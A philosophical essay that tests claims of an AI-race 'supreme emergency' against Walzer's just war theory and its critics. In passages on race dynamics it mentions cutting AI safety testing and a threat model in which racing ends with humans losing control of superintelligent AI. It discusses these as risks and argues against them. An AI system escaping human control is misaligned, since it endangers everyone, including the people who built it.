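# Loss of national primacy and loss of political survival in AI emergency claims

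## What a supreme emergency is, and how AI rivalry came to be described as one

A supreme emergency, in the ethics of war, is a danger so close and so terrible that a state facing it may break rules it must otherwise keep, including the rule against deliberately killing civilians. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer set out the standard version of the idea in 1977, using Britain's position after the fall of France in 1940 as his model. Philosophers call this permission the supreme emergency exemption. Some people now argue for an all-out race with China in artificial intelligence in the same way, claiming that a rival's lead would be so catastrophic that ordinary restraints no longer apply. Whether their arguments work depends a good deal on what the country in second place would lose.

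The exemption comes from just war theory, a tradition of moral thought which holds that war is sometimes permissible but always bound by rules. The theory separates the question of when a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the question of how it may fight (*jus in bello*), so even a state with an excellent cause may not massacre people. The central rule about fighting protects noncombatants. An army may target soldiers and munitions factories, but not people who take no part in the war. Attacks on military targets also kill civilians, and theorists debate how many such deaths an army may foresee and accept, but the rule forbids making those deaths the purpose of an attack. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, describes one camp that treats civilian immunity as absolute and another that would override it only in the most extreme circumstances.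 Walzer belongs to the second camp.

### From Churchill's phrase to Walzer's exemption

The phrase "supreme emergency" is Winston Churchill's, and he used it in 1939 about Norwegian shipping lanes, as Walzer (1977) recounts in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Germany got much of its iron ore from northern Sweden. In winter, when the Baltic froze, the ore went by rail to the Norwegian port of Narvik and then by ship down the coast, inside neutral waters where the British navy could not lawfully intercept it. Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, wanted to mine those waters. He told the Cabinet that a British defeat would be fatal to every small country in Europe, and that "the letter of the law must not in supreme emergency obstruct" the states defending the law.

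Walzer finds this argument morally strong but factually premature. No Allied army had yet fought a battle, and the British, confident in their navy, were hoping for a quick victory rather than trying to stave off defeat. They laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day, and Germany's ore supply was safe for the rest of the war. So Churchill's original case fails the standard that Walzer later built on his phrase, and the citizens of a neutral country suffered for the mistake.

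That standard, in chapter 16 of the book, has two criteria, and both must be met. The danger must be imminent, and it must be of "an unusual and horrifying kind". An army about to lose a border province faces a danger that is close but ordinary, while a monstrous threat decades away leaves time for other remedies. Walzer notes that people at war rarely agree on how serious their danger is, so they tend to rely on its closeness alone. His example is the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who predicted in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised. Walzer answers that anyone facing defeat has his back to the wall, and that what matters is what the victor will do next. Talk of AI races often resembles Baldwin's argument, since so much of it concerns how few years or months remain. Imminence is a fair thing to argue about, but the subject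 here is the nature of the danger.

Walzer's central example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in June 1940, Britain had no great-power ally until the Soviet Union entered the war a year later. Walzer dates the emergency from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when German armies were winning everywhere. The bomber force was the only weapon with which Britain could hurt Germany directly, and it could not hit much smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target at all, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. British orders changed to suit what the planes could hit. In June 1940 a directive prohibited indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, crews were instructed to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 the aiming points were residential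 districts and expressly not the dockyards or aircraft factories.

Walzer defends the early part of this campaign as a wager that sets a crime that is certain, the killing of innocent people, against an immeasurable evil, a Nazi victory. He thinks a leader who has looked honestly for alternatives and found none must commit the crime. It is still a crime in an important sense, because the victims keep their full rights and the leader is guilty of overriding them.

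The permission is also temporary. In July 1942 Churchill observed that Russian resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways of winning. Walzer argues that from about then Britain had no right to go on bombing cities. He estimates that the raids killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, over the whole war. Most of the civilian deaths came after that point in 1942. Walzer also rejects the remaining defence, that the raids would shorten the war and save lives overall. Primoratz holds that no emergency justified any of the campaign.

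### Six losses

Britain would have lost nearly everything at once if the Nazis had won, so the example is of limited help with a rival who threatens only some of what a country has. Walzer knew this, and asks what defeat entails. His list of possibilities runs from a minor change of borders and a loss of face for the leaders, through heavy indemnities, political reconstruction and the surrender of independence, to the exile or murder of millions. The list needs adjusting for an AI race, because nobody expects the winner to demand reparations. The table sets out six losses in rough order of gravity, each next to the nearest item in Walzer's list.

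| Loss | What it means | Nearest item in Walzer's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First rank | The end of primacy, which is being the most powerful state, militarily, economically or technologically | Loss of face |
| 2. Relative economic position | A smaller share of the world's output and trade, even if the country keeps getting richer | Heavy indemnities |
| 3. Freedom of action abroad | Less ability to protect allies, use force at a distance or resist pressure in foreign policy | None |
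| 4. Self-government | The end of a people's ability to choose its rulers, laws and policies without another state's dictation | Surrender of national independence |
| 5. A way of life, through forced change | An outside power compels a people to give up institutions, beliefs or customs | Political reconstruction, at its most thorough |
| 6. Enslavement, expulsion or extermination | The people are no longer free, no longer in their country, or no longer alive | Exile or murder of millions |

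The boundaries between some of these losses are unclear. A state with primacy may also have hegemony, using its strength to set the rules other states live by, and it can lose hegemony well before it loses first place. Satellite states, which keep their flag and their seat at the United Nations but take direction from a stronger power, fall somewhere between the third loss and the fourth. The fourth and fifth losses can be partial or temporary. After 1945 the American occupation authorities gave Japan a constitution that required laws on relations between the sexes to be based on their essential equality. This was political reconstruction by a foreign army, and it reached well into family life. Walzer, in a preface he added in 2006, thinks it defensible, partly because the Japanese can now repeal the provision if a majority wants to. Japan lost self-government for some years, and part of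 an older way of life for longer, but it did not cease to exist as a people.

In Walzer's account, a supreme emergency threatens a political community, meaning a people with shared institutions and a common life handed down over generations, as distinct from its current government. Political survival means that this community continues to exist and govern itself. The sixth loss plainly ends that. Philosophers dispute whether the fourth loss alone does, and much of the disagreement over AI is about the same question. Walzer also hesitates to extend the exemption to a danger facing only one country, since the Nazi threat was to all of Europe. He is ultimately inclined to allow it, but the threat he has in mind is "enslavement or extermination", the bottom row of the table.

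### The AI claim

The claim that AI rivalry belongs on this scale rests on two technical ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence would be far more capable still. AGI might soon lead to superintelligence, because AI systems that help to build their successors could set off an accelerating cycle, an "intelligence explosion". A state has an AI lead if it has more capable AI than its rival or much more of it. In an intelligence explosion, a modest lead could quickly grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The race argument depends on a lead that large, or at least a serious chance of one, though most imaginable AI leads would be smaller.

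Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the idea of a race took hold in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The atomic bomb is another of Walzer's cases. Many of the scientists who pressed Roosevelt to build it were refugees who feared that Hitler would get one first, and Walzer counts that fear as a real supreme emergency. That emergency ended in November 1944, when they learned that the Germans had made little progress. The programme continued, and the United States used the bomb on Japan, which in Walzer's view had never posed a comparable threat. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

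By the autumn of 2026 the claim had reached cabinet level. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Taken literally, his words rank losing the race above any other harm a state can suffer, though a looser reading fits every row of the table. *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* (Zhou, 2026) covered a similar warning from a Chinese academic in July. That warning described a decline in national power that might shift the balance of leverage over Taiwan, which is the first loss in the table and perhaps the third.

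### What the exemption would permit

Walzer was writing about leaders who must decide whether to kill civilians during a war. Advocates of an AI race want permission to act in peacetime, mostly in ways that don't involve killing civilians.

The most common is permission to drop safety precautions, such as testing a system thoroughly before using it. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the logic in its starkest form. If coming second is fatal, each side has reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI so that the other cannot deploy first. The article calls this trap the "suicide region". A milder version is already policy. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define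 alignment, but in AI the word usually refers to whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended. The strategy treats testing and certification rules as possible "blockers", sets up a board with power to waive requirements that are not in statute, and aims to have new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Yet the declared aim is "Military AI Dominance", so the strategy applies a wartime standard of risk to the loss of primacy, the first loss on the list.

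Rendall and colleagues also consider sabotage, including cyberattacks on a rival's AI programme and strikes on its data centres. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless, though they add that Washington did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Third countries could suffer too. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Like Norway in 1939, Taiwan lies on a great power's supply line.

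Some of these measures need no exemption. A government that spends more on research or recruits a rival's engineers overrides nobody's rights. In his 2006 preface, Walzer also calls for a separate, more permissive theory of force short of war, which would cover measures such as embargoes and no-fly zones, though he has in mind brutal regimes with a record of aggression or mass murder. Such a theory might cover a cyberattack that damages only machines, but it would not cover bombing a data centre with its staff inside or a policy that knowingly drew Taiwan into a war.

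Dropping precautions is the hardest case to place. Nobody who cuts short a safety test means to hurt anyone, and a smaller wrong seems to need a smaller emergency to excuse it. That reasoning is probably right for a few weeks' less testing of a limited system, but it is much less convincing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with people losing control of AI altogether, which would put everyone's survival at risk, including that of the racing country's own citizens. A government might then risk the sixth loss, for the whole world, to avoid the first. The size of that risk is very uncertain, and Walzer, discussing the Iraq war, says that leaders are not morally allowed an optimistic view of the costs when other people will bear the risks.

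Anyone who claims a supreme emergency over AI therefore needs to show which of the six losses a rival's lead would bring, and how, and then why a loss of that kind is grave enough to ethically excuse what the state proposes to do.

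## Walzer's line: a people's continued existence, not its rank

Walzer deals with national rank most directly in a chapter on neutrality, just before he turns to supreme emergency. On 4 August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the Reichstag that German troops had entered neutral Belgium. He admitted that this broke international law and called it a wrong that Germany would try to put right once it had achieved its military aims. He argued that Germany was in a state of necessity, and that "necessity knows no law". He said France was ready to attack and could wait, but Germany could not. A country in that position, fighting for its "highest possession", could in his view think only of how to hack its way through.

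Walzer rather respects the speech because Bethmann Hollweg accepted that Belgium had rights and argued that Germany must override them, as an honest plea of necessity requires. He did not pretend that the Belgians had taken sides or that French troops had got there first. But anyone who makes such a plea is claiming both that the state has no other way to avoid defeat and that avoiding that defeat is morally essential. Walzer thinks both claims must be true before the state may violate a neutral's rights.

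The claim about strategy was weak. The German General Staff had long favoured the route through Belgium because it promised a quick victory over France before Russia could attack in full force in the east. Germany had other ways to defend its territory. Bethmann Hollweg warned of a French attack on the army's flank along the lower Rhine, but as Walzer points out, the French could outflank the Germans there only if the Germans had massed further north, on the Belgian border. The invasion offered Germany a better chance of winning with fewer German deaths, by inflicting harm on Belgium.

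Walzer guesses that Bethmann Hollweg thought Germany's highest possession was honour or military glory. He answers that honour and glory "belong to the realm of freedom, not necessity". States can choose to do without them. A German victory would have been morally necessary only if Germany's "survival as an independent nation" or the lives of its people had been at stake. Even on the most favourable view of the German cause, the stakes were Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871, and Germany's African colonies.

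Provinces and colonies did much to make a state a great power in 1914, because they brought wealth and prestige and let its government act far from home. Walzer's answer to Bethmann Hollweg therefore applies to most of what a country loses when it slips from first place. It would be odd to hold that Germany could not justly invade Belgium to keep an empire but that a modern state may do something comparable to keep a technological lead.

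A footnote in the same chapter addresses wealth. Walzer argues that a neutral state may stay out of other people's wars because some of its citizens would die if it joined. He doubts that the argument works for their property and prosperity. A state that can hurt an aggressor by cutting off trade seems bound to do it, even at considerable economic cost to itself, unless the measure is likely to drag it into the fighting. His example is the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy during its war on Ethiopia. It seems to follow, though Walzer does not say so, that if a country may have to give up a good deal of prosperity to help strangers, it can hardly have a right to kill strangers to keep that prosperity.

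Walzer also warns against trusting wartime forecasts of what a rival's victory would mean. In April 1917 President Wilson told Congress that neutrality was no longer feasible because the peace of the world and the freedom of its peoples were involved. Walzer finds it strange that anyone thought any outcome of the First World War would be a universal threat to peace and freedom, or at least a worse threat than the actual outcome. Wilson was not stupid, and others shared his opinion. Claims about AI rivalry are also forecasts, and AI has a much shorter record to judge from than the German army had.

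### An "ordinary" kind of conquest

Japan is a harder test, because it was an aggressor on an enormous scale in the Second World War. Walzer nevertheless says its rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" than Germany's, and that the Allies had to defeat them but had no need to conquer the country and overthrow its government.

Walzer says this while rejecting the usual defence of bombing Hiroshima. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, argued that the atomic bomb prevented a much greater slaughter. American planners thought that invading the main islands might prolong the war until late 1946 and cause as many as a million more American casualties, with Japanese losses higher still. Walzer agrees that such a slaughter would have been a great evil, but objects that the Americans themselves were threatening it. The British could argue in 1940 that unless they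 bombed cities, the Germans would win the war, establish a tyranny and slaughter their opponents. In 1945 the Americans could say only that the alternative to dropping the bomb was for them to invade Japan and go on burning its cities. They faced that choice because they insisted on unconditional surrender, and they could have tried negotiating first.

Walzer generalizes from this that the prospect of disaster to a political community can override the rights of innocent people, but the speed or scope of a victory cannot. Many arguments for an AI race are about scope. The American military's declared aim of AI dominance, for instance, is to win by a wide margin. It would meet Walzer's standard only if someone could show that a narrower margin, or a modest deficit, would expose Americans to the kind of disaster he has in mind.

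The philosopher Stephen Nathanson, as Primoratz reports, objects to the word "ordinary" because Japanese atrocities were also systematic and vast, and vivid accounts of them horrify people in much the same way as accounts of Nazi crimes. Walzer's own chapter quotes an American official on the millions of Chinese who died in the Japanese invasion. Perhaps the best defence is that a danger must threaten somebody in particular. By the summer of 1945 Japan could not have destroyed the United States as a people, whatever it had done in China, while a Chinese government in the late 1930s might have had a much better claim to a supreme emergency. But Walzer does not make that distinction, and he writes as though Japan's war had been of the lesser kind from the start. If he was wrong about Japan, his mistake was about the facts of Japanese rule, and the standard he applied to them could still be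 right.

### Why continuity carries so much weight

In the 1977 book, Walzer admits that he cannot fully explain why political communities should have this privilege. Someone whose life is in danger may fight the attacker, but most people think he may not kill a bystander to save himself. The exemption lets a community do something very similar. Walzer doubts that the number of lives in a nation explains the difference, because large nations would then have rights that small ones lacked. He is also unwilling to give communal life "a kind of transcendence" that he does not believe it has. In the end he relies on the thought that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred would be unbearable.

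Walzer tried again in "Emergency Ethics", a 1988 lecture later included in his collection *Arguing about War* (2004). In the central passage, which Primoratz quotes, he says that a supreme emergency threatens a community's "ongoingness", its continuity from one generation to the next. A threat to its "present territorial extension or governmental structure or prestige or honor" is not enough. People who lose that continuity face "moral as well as physical extinction", the end of their way of life along with many of their lives. The only greater loss Walzer can imagine is the destruction of humanity.

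Two of the exclusions repeat the answer to Bethmann Hollweg. Territory covers Alsace-Lorraine, and Walzer suspected the chancellor of fighting for prestige and honour. Primacy is more than prestige, since it consists of real military and economic strength, but on the lecture's account strength cannot count as valuable in itself. A government could still coherently argue that strength protects its people's continuity, and that without first place it would soon be unable to protect them. Its moral case would then depend entirely on the threat to continuity, and it would have to show that the threat was real.

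The idea behind ongoingness comes from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman and critic of the French Revolution, who described political society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Walzer had already used this idea in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) to answer four critics who thought he valued states above individuals. The partnership is a metaphor for an understanding that forms over a long time, as people inherit a common life, change it somewhat and pass it on. A later government can recover a lost province, and citizens can rebuild institutions that a bad ruler has wrecked. But if the people who carry on the common life are dead or scattered, nobody is left to rebuild it. On this view, the living are partly looking after the common life for others, which may be why Walzer thinks that leaders may sacrifice themselves, but not their countrymen,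 for the moral law.

Burke's partnership does not require a people to be the most powerful. Most peoples never have been, yet they still hand down a common life. Only one state can be the most powerful at any time, so if lacking primacy threatened a people's ongoingness, every other people would now be in a supreme emergency.

The critics' charge that Walzer cares more about states than about people seems mistaken, or at least overstated. In his reply, Walzer treats the government as an instrument that citizens use to defend one another. The community's claim to be left alone rests on the rights of living people to belong to a historic community and to express its culture in their own political forms. Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, uses this idea to explain the exemption, arguing that each community forms a moral world and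 shapes its members' identities. Individuals therefore have an interest of the highest order in belonging to an autonomous community, and a threat to its existence is a disaster for each of them. This explains why the loss is so grave better than it explains why members may kill outsiders to prevent it, since the outsiders have communities and identities too. Walzer never claims to have removed that difficulty, which is why he insists that the leaders who give the order are guilty of a crime.

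Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends the resulting permission as "tightly cabined". Calder, in a 2005 review of *Arguing about War*, is less sure that it is so narrow, because people can describe both a community and a threat to it in many ways. He takes the case of Israeli settlers whom their own government was about to move out of the Gaza Strip. They were plausibly a community, and eviction plausibly threatened its ongoingness, so Calder asks whether they could have turned to violence beyond the usual moral limits. He finds no criteria in Walzer that would stop them, or others like them, from using the argument as an excuse.

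Walzer has a partial reply. The settlers were a small part of a people, and they faced relocation within their own country, which is far short of physical extinction. But Calder's worry is worth keeping in mind with AI, because almost any large technological change can look like the end of somebody's way of life. Walzer does say in the lecture that replacing a community would mean eliminating its people or transforming their way of life by force, so he evidently means coercion, not mere change.

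Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, also asks whether the stakes in Walzer's account are the extinction of a society or of a whole civilization. If only a civilization counts, almost no purely national loss could qualify, but Walzer seems in his lecture to settle on the single community. Waldron also considers whether the idea applies neutrally, so that one's enemies could use it as well. Neutrality is a simple test for claims about AI. If being second were a supreme emergency for the United States, it would be one for China too, and whichever country is behind today could already claim the exemption. Few American advocates of a race would accept that, which suggests that they are relying on a belief about what China would do with a lead.

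### Whether losing independence is enough

Walzer's position is much less clear when a people would survive with its language and customs intact but under another state's direction. He never says outright whether that is a supreme emergency, and some of his remarks suggest that it is while others suggest that it isn't.

Walzer's reply to Bethmann Hollweg is the best evidence that he thinks a threat to a nation's independence can make victory necessary, even if its people's lives are not at stake. He says victory would have been necessary if Germany's survival as an independent nation *or* the lives of its people had been at stake. In the next chapter he calls the "survival and freedom" of political communities the highest values of international society, and says Churchill's warning about the "independent life" of Europe's small countries was the exact truth. His chapter on nuclear deterrence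 suggests the same view, since he thinks a country may threaten retaliation partly to protect its "existence as an independent nation-state".

But Walzer also writes of "enslavement or extermination" and, a few lines later, of peoples "enslaved or massacred". His list of possible defeats also separates the surrender of independence from the exile or murder of millions, though he does not say where on the list a supreme emergency begins. Primoratz counts four formulations of supreme emergency in Walzer's work, with "survival and freedom" as the loosest.

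Walzer's 1980 explanation of "enslavement" weighs against removing the conflict by reading the word loosely to include political subjection, as people do when they speak of enslaved nations. His critic Gerald Doppelt had taken it to mean the forced resettlement of large numbers of people, because the book discusses how Spain treated Cubans in the 1890s. Walzer replied in a footnote that by enslavement he meant enslavement, and that the dictionary definition would do well enough.

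The footnote concerns when foreign armies may invade a country to stop its government from massacring or enslaving its own subjects. (Walzer adds there that he would now include the expulsion of very large numbers of people.) So it does not prove what he meant in the chapter on supreme emergency. But the word he explains there comes from the same book, and both passages pair it with massacre in nearly the same way. It would be surprising if he had meant chattel slavery in one chapter and something much milder in another. The citizens of a satellite state are not slaves in the dictionary sense. They can own property, marry and work for wages, even if a foreign government can veto their choice of ministers.

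Walzer's chapters on 1914 and the Second World War give little support to some interpreters' view that he treats political subjugation as "ordinary defeat" and not as a threat to a community's existence. These interpreters also count life under a puppet regime or as a satellite as ordinary defeat. Neither chapter uses that phrase or discusses puppets or satellites. The closest passage contrasts mere defeat with "a defeat likely to bring disaster to a political community", which leaves open whether subjugation is such a disaster. Walzer does say that Germany's dangers in 1914 were "of a more ordinary kind", but his reason is that Germany's survival was not in danger, so the remark cannot show that losing independence is ordinary.

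The 1988 lecture gives the interpreters better support, because it excludes threats to a community's governmental structure, which a puppet regime does change. But the phrase more naturally describes a change in the form of government, such as a republic replacing a monarchy, which a people can make for itself while remaining independent. Taking orders from abroad is a different kind of loss, and the lecture's list of exclusions doesn't clearly cover it.

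Each reading also has trouble with one of Walzer's own examples. If only enslavement and extermination count, his central case is in doubt. Primoratz reports Nathanson's argument that Britain in 1940 faced neither, although other peoples in Europe did. If any loss of independence counts, Germany was in a supreme emergency of its own in 1945, when it was about to lose its independence completely. One could reply that only a state fighting a just war may use the exemption, which is how Lund presents the doctrine. But the occupation itself also counts against the broad reading. In his 2006 preface, Walzer describes how the Western Allies rebuilt German democracy, with parties from before the Nazi period soon active again. The Germans' common life continued even though they had lost their self-government for a time.

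The two cases fit together if what matters is who takes a country's independence and what they are likely to do next. Independence and survival were hard to separate for Britain in 1940, because a people that surrenders to a murderous regime loses its protection against murder. Surrender to an occupier who plans to hold elections and leave is a serious but recoverable loss. This seems the most sympathetic way to make Walzer consistent, but he does not put it this way himself, and it leaves out the awkward middle case of a permanent foreign ruler who is not murderous.

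The dispute is only about whether a people may break the rules of war. Walzer holds that states have rights to territorial integrity and political sovereignty, and that an army that invades them commits aggression even if it means well. A people may therefore fight for its independence, and certainly may spend money and seek allies to protect it. If losing independence falls short of a supreme emergency, the people must still fight within the rules, and may have to accept defeat if it cannot win that way.

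### What made a German atomic bomb an emergency

Walzer comes closest to the problem of a technological race when he discusses the atomic scientists. In August 1945 the American critic Dwight Macdonald complained that the scientists had accepted the job of building the bomb because they thought of themselves as technicians and "not as complete men". Walzer thinks Macdonald was wrong, because the scientists sought out the work themselves. Men like Einstein wanted an American bomb to deter Hitler from using a German one. Einstein later said that he would never have lifted a finger if he had known that the Germans would fail.

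The scientists feared that Germany might soon have the bomb and that Hitler would use it to win the war and extend his rule. The news of November 1944 removed only the first fear, but for Walzer that was enough to end their emergency, even though the Nazi regime was still fighting and as murderous as ever. The emergency also depended on the second fear. If the only consequence of a German bomb had been to make German physics the best in the world, the refugees would have had no reason to go to Roosevelt.

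Walzer makes the same point about Iraq. The American government justified its 2003 invasion mainly by the danger that Saddam Hussein had, or would soon have, weapons of mass destruction. France already had such weapons, and nobody considered invading it. Washington was alarmed by the prospect of these weapons in the hands of a regime that had attacked its neighbours and massacred its own people. Walzer still opposed the invasion, because he thought states should go to war over the evil that others are doing, not the evil they are capable of doing. Building a deterrent is a much milder response than invading a country, so the scientists could reasonably act on a forecast where an invader could not.

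The size of a rival's lead in AI is therefore only part of the matter. Advocates of a race often concentrate on how many months separate the best American and Chinese systems, or on how quickly a small gap might grow. Both concern whether a rival could do something terrible. Walzer would also want to know what the rival would probably do, and to whom, and he would expect people to keep checking. The scientists' story is discouraging on this last point, because by the time Einstein learned the truth about the German programme, the American one had largely finished its work, and the people who had started it had no say in what happened next.

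Suppose a rival gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI. If it were likely to use that advantage to massacre or enslave another people, Walzer would count the danger as the kind an emergency requires. If it simply became richer and more powerful than everyone else, he would not, however painful the change was for the country it overtook. The remaining possibility is that it would leave other peoples alive and mostly undisturbed but dictate their policies, and Walzer's writings don't settle that case. It may be the likeliest of the three, because a state that could impose its will on all its rivals would have little need to kill them.

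## Stricter views: only extermination or expulsion counts, or nothing does

Primoratz takes a firm position on the case that Walzer leaves open. If a people would keep its lives and its land but lose its independence, he thinks it may not deliberately kill civilians to prevent that. He reaches this view by collecting the ways in which Walzer describes a supreme emergency and asking which of them could justify anything so terrible. He finds four:

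- a threat to morality itself;
- the extermination or enslavement of many peoples, which is what Europe faced in 1940;
- the extermination or enslavement of one people;
- a threat to one community's "survival and freedom".

Primoratz calls the idea of a threat to morality itself unintelligible. He cannot picture human life without morality, however damaged that life might be, and he points out that both prisoners and guards in the Nazi and Soviet camps went on thinking and acting morally. The philosopher C.A.J. Coady gives an example from Belsen in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. Hanna Levy-Haas, who survived the camp, recorded in her diary an argument with another prisoner, a professor, who held that morality did not apply there because survival came first. She answered that this meant betraying one's principles to save one's skin. If prisoners could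 still have that argument in Belsen, it is hard to see how a foreign government could use AI to abolish morality.

"Survival and freedom" fails for a different reason, because the phrase has two meanings. It may mean that an enemy is about to exterminate or enslave the people, which Walzer has already covered, or that the state will lose its political independence. Primoratz thinks the loss of independence is far too small to justify killing and maiming civilians wholesale. Some states have no moral legitimacy, and the world may be better without them. Even when a legitimate state loses its independence, its people do not lose "everything decent in our lives", which is how Walzer described the Nazi threat. In his entry on terrorism for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Primoratz calls the loss of independence "at most, a political disaster". He thinks Walzer moves between the two meanings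 and so extends a response that might be justified against genocide to the fall of a state.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Coady similarly complains that Walzer conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life. Even a fairly benign occupation may restrict speech and worship and leave the occupied people as second-class citizens. But peoples have adapted to such conditions throughout history, and some have even flourished a little. Coady does not find it obvious that anyone may slaughter innocent people to avoid such conditions, or even notably worse ones.

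Neither philosopher denies that independence is worth defending. They deny only that it is worth a massacre.

### Moral disaster, and the hope of the enslaved

Primoratz then separates extermination from enslavement. Extermination has one meaning, but enslavement can mean slavery in the ancient world, what the Nazis planned for the peoples of Eastern Europe, or the milder oppression that Western politicians had in mind when they spoke of "enslaved nations" during the Cold War. Primoratz thinks anyone would prefer any of these to extermination. He also argues that extermination is irreversible, while the enslaved can always hope that someone will free them. He therefore leaves enslavement out of his own account.

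Primoratz adds ethnic cleansing, the violent removal of a people from its land. A people needs a homeland to keep up its traditions and institutions, so expelling it ends its continuity almost as effectively as killing it. He finds it strange that Walzer never considers this. That is a little unfair, since Walzer includes the exile of millions in his list of possible defeats, though he does leave expulsion out of his definition of the emergency. Primoratz calls the extermination and ethnic cleansing of an entire people moral disasters, and he thinks nothing else could even raise the question of deliberately attacking civilians.

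Primoratz holds that even a moral disaster does not by itself justify attacking civilians. Walzer would let a desperate leader gamble the lives of enemy civilians on a plan that might work. Primoratz objects that these civilians are innocent and that nobody may gamble with their lives. He requires the leader to have very strong reasons to believe both that the attack will succeed and that nothing else will. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he calls terrorism "almost absolutely wrong" and suggests that perhaps no case in history has met these conditions.

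Reversibility probably can't fully justify Primoratz's distinction between expulsion and enslavement, because expulsion is sometimes reversible too. Stalin deported the Chechens to Central Asia in 1944, and many of them went home in the late 1950s. If finality is what matters, ethnic cleansing looks closer to enslavement than to extermination. If the size of the wrong matters more, the chattel slavery of an entire people seems bad enough to qualify. Primoratz may see some of this difficulty himself, because in the encyclopedia he says people might think enslavement a moral disaster before he sets out the stricter view that excludes it.

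Enslaved people's hope also depends on their rulers' weaknesses. Empires run out of money, soldiers refuse to shoot, and foreign armies invade. Someone who believes in decisive strategic advantage could reply that an AI-equipped tyranny might have none of these weaknesses, since machines could do the work of its soldiers and informers and no foreign army could challenge it. If that were true, enslavement could be as final as death, and Primoratz would lose his main reason for excluding it. This would not show that a loss of independence also qualifies, because he excludes that loss for not being terrible enough, and lasting longer would not make a bearable loss as terrible as a massacre.

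### Whether frightened people can be trusted with an exemption

Nathanson (2010) argues in *The supreme emergency exception* that Walzer cannot consistently condemn terrorism and keep his supreme emergency exemption. Walzer defines terrorism as the random killing of civilians for a political goal, and the early British raids on German cities fit that definition. Nathanson wants to keep the condemnation and give up the exemption.

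Nathanson's other objection, which Primoratz quotes from an earlier article, is about how frightened people behave. He grants that "extermination or enslavement" is a clear enough standard, but doubts that people facing a lesser disaster will respect it, because any urgent threat is likely to feel supreme to those facing it. His example is the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which came nowhere near threatening Americans with extermination or enslavement. Many Americans still felt that their way of life and their civilization were in danger, and that any means of preventing another attack would be justified. Nathanson adds that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably felt much the same about the United States.

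Nathanson would therefore make the ban on attacking civilians absolute. Primoratz explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Nathanson defends the ban as a rule-consequentialist, someone who chooses moral rules by the results of adopting them. Nathanson thinks a ban with no exceptions will prevent more killing than one with a vague exception that governments apply to themselves.

Primoratz replies that people can misunderstand or misapply any moral rule, and that this does not show the rule is wrong. He also thinks slippery-slope warnings lose force the more people stand to lose by obeying the rule. He imagines telling a people on the verge of extermination that they are right about the danger, and right that attacking civilians is their only chance, but that they must not do it because others might later abuse the precedent. It is hard to believe this would give them a good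 reason to accept their fate. The rule-consequentialists Richard Brandt and Brad Hooker agree with him. Both think the best set of rules would include one that requires people to prevent disaster, even by breaking another rule.

Primoratz seems right about what that people may do. But Nathanson is also asking what rule governments should announce in advance, and on that question history supports him. Coady describes how readily some intellectuals accepted torture after 2001, often in situations far short of a supreme emergency. The philosopher Henry Shue, a strong opponent of torture, allowed in the 1970s that it might be permissible in extreme cases. By 2006 he had withdrawn that exception, because he thought the imagined cases belonged to "dreamland" and distracted people from how governments use torture in practice.

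A narrower definition of the emergency may not help much either. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, considers the Serbs who fought in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s. They believed they had reason to expect that defeat would bring massacre and forced expulsion, so they could have claimed an emergency of their own. Bellamy does not find that claim very plausible. But massacre and expulsion are very close to the two disasters that Primoratz accepts, so only good evidence about the enemy's intentions, and not Primoratz's stricter definition, could have stopped anyone from making the claim.

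A sudden Chinese breakthrough in AI would probably frighten Americans in a similar way. They would sincerely feel that their way of life was in danger, but that feeling would be weak evidence of what China was going to do.

### Rawls and the fate of civilized life

The political philosopher John Rawls also accepted an exemption. In a note to *50 Years After Hiroshima* (1995), he says that he is following Walzer, and he judges the same cases in nearly the same way. He holds that Britain could properly bomb German cities while it stood alone, and perhaps until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault, but that the United States never had such an excuse against Japan.

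Rawls's reasons are different, however. He thinks nobody could allow Germany to win because of the nature and history of constitutional democracy and its place in European culture, and because of the peculiar evil of Nazism and what it meant for civilized society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he says that the exemption protects all well-ordered societies, meaning liberal societies and those non-liberal ones that respect basic human rights and do not attack their neighbours. Neither work rests the case on Britain's own survival.

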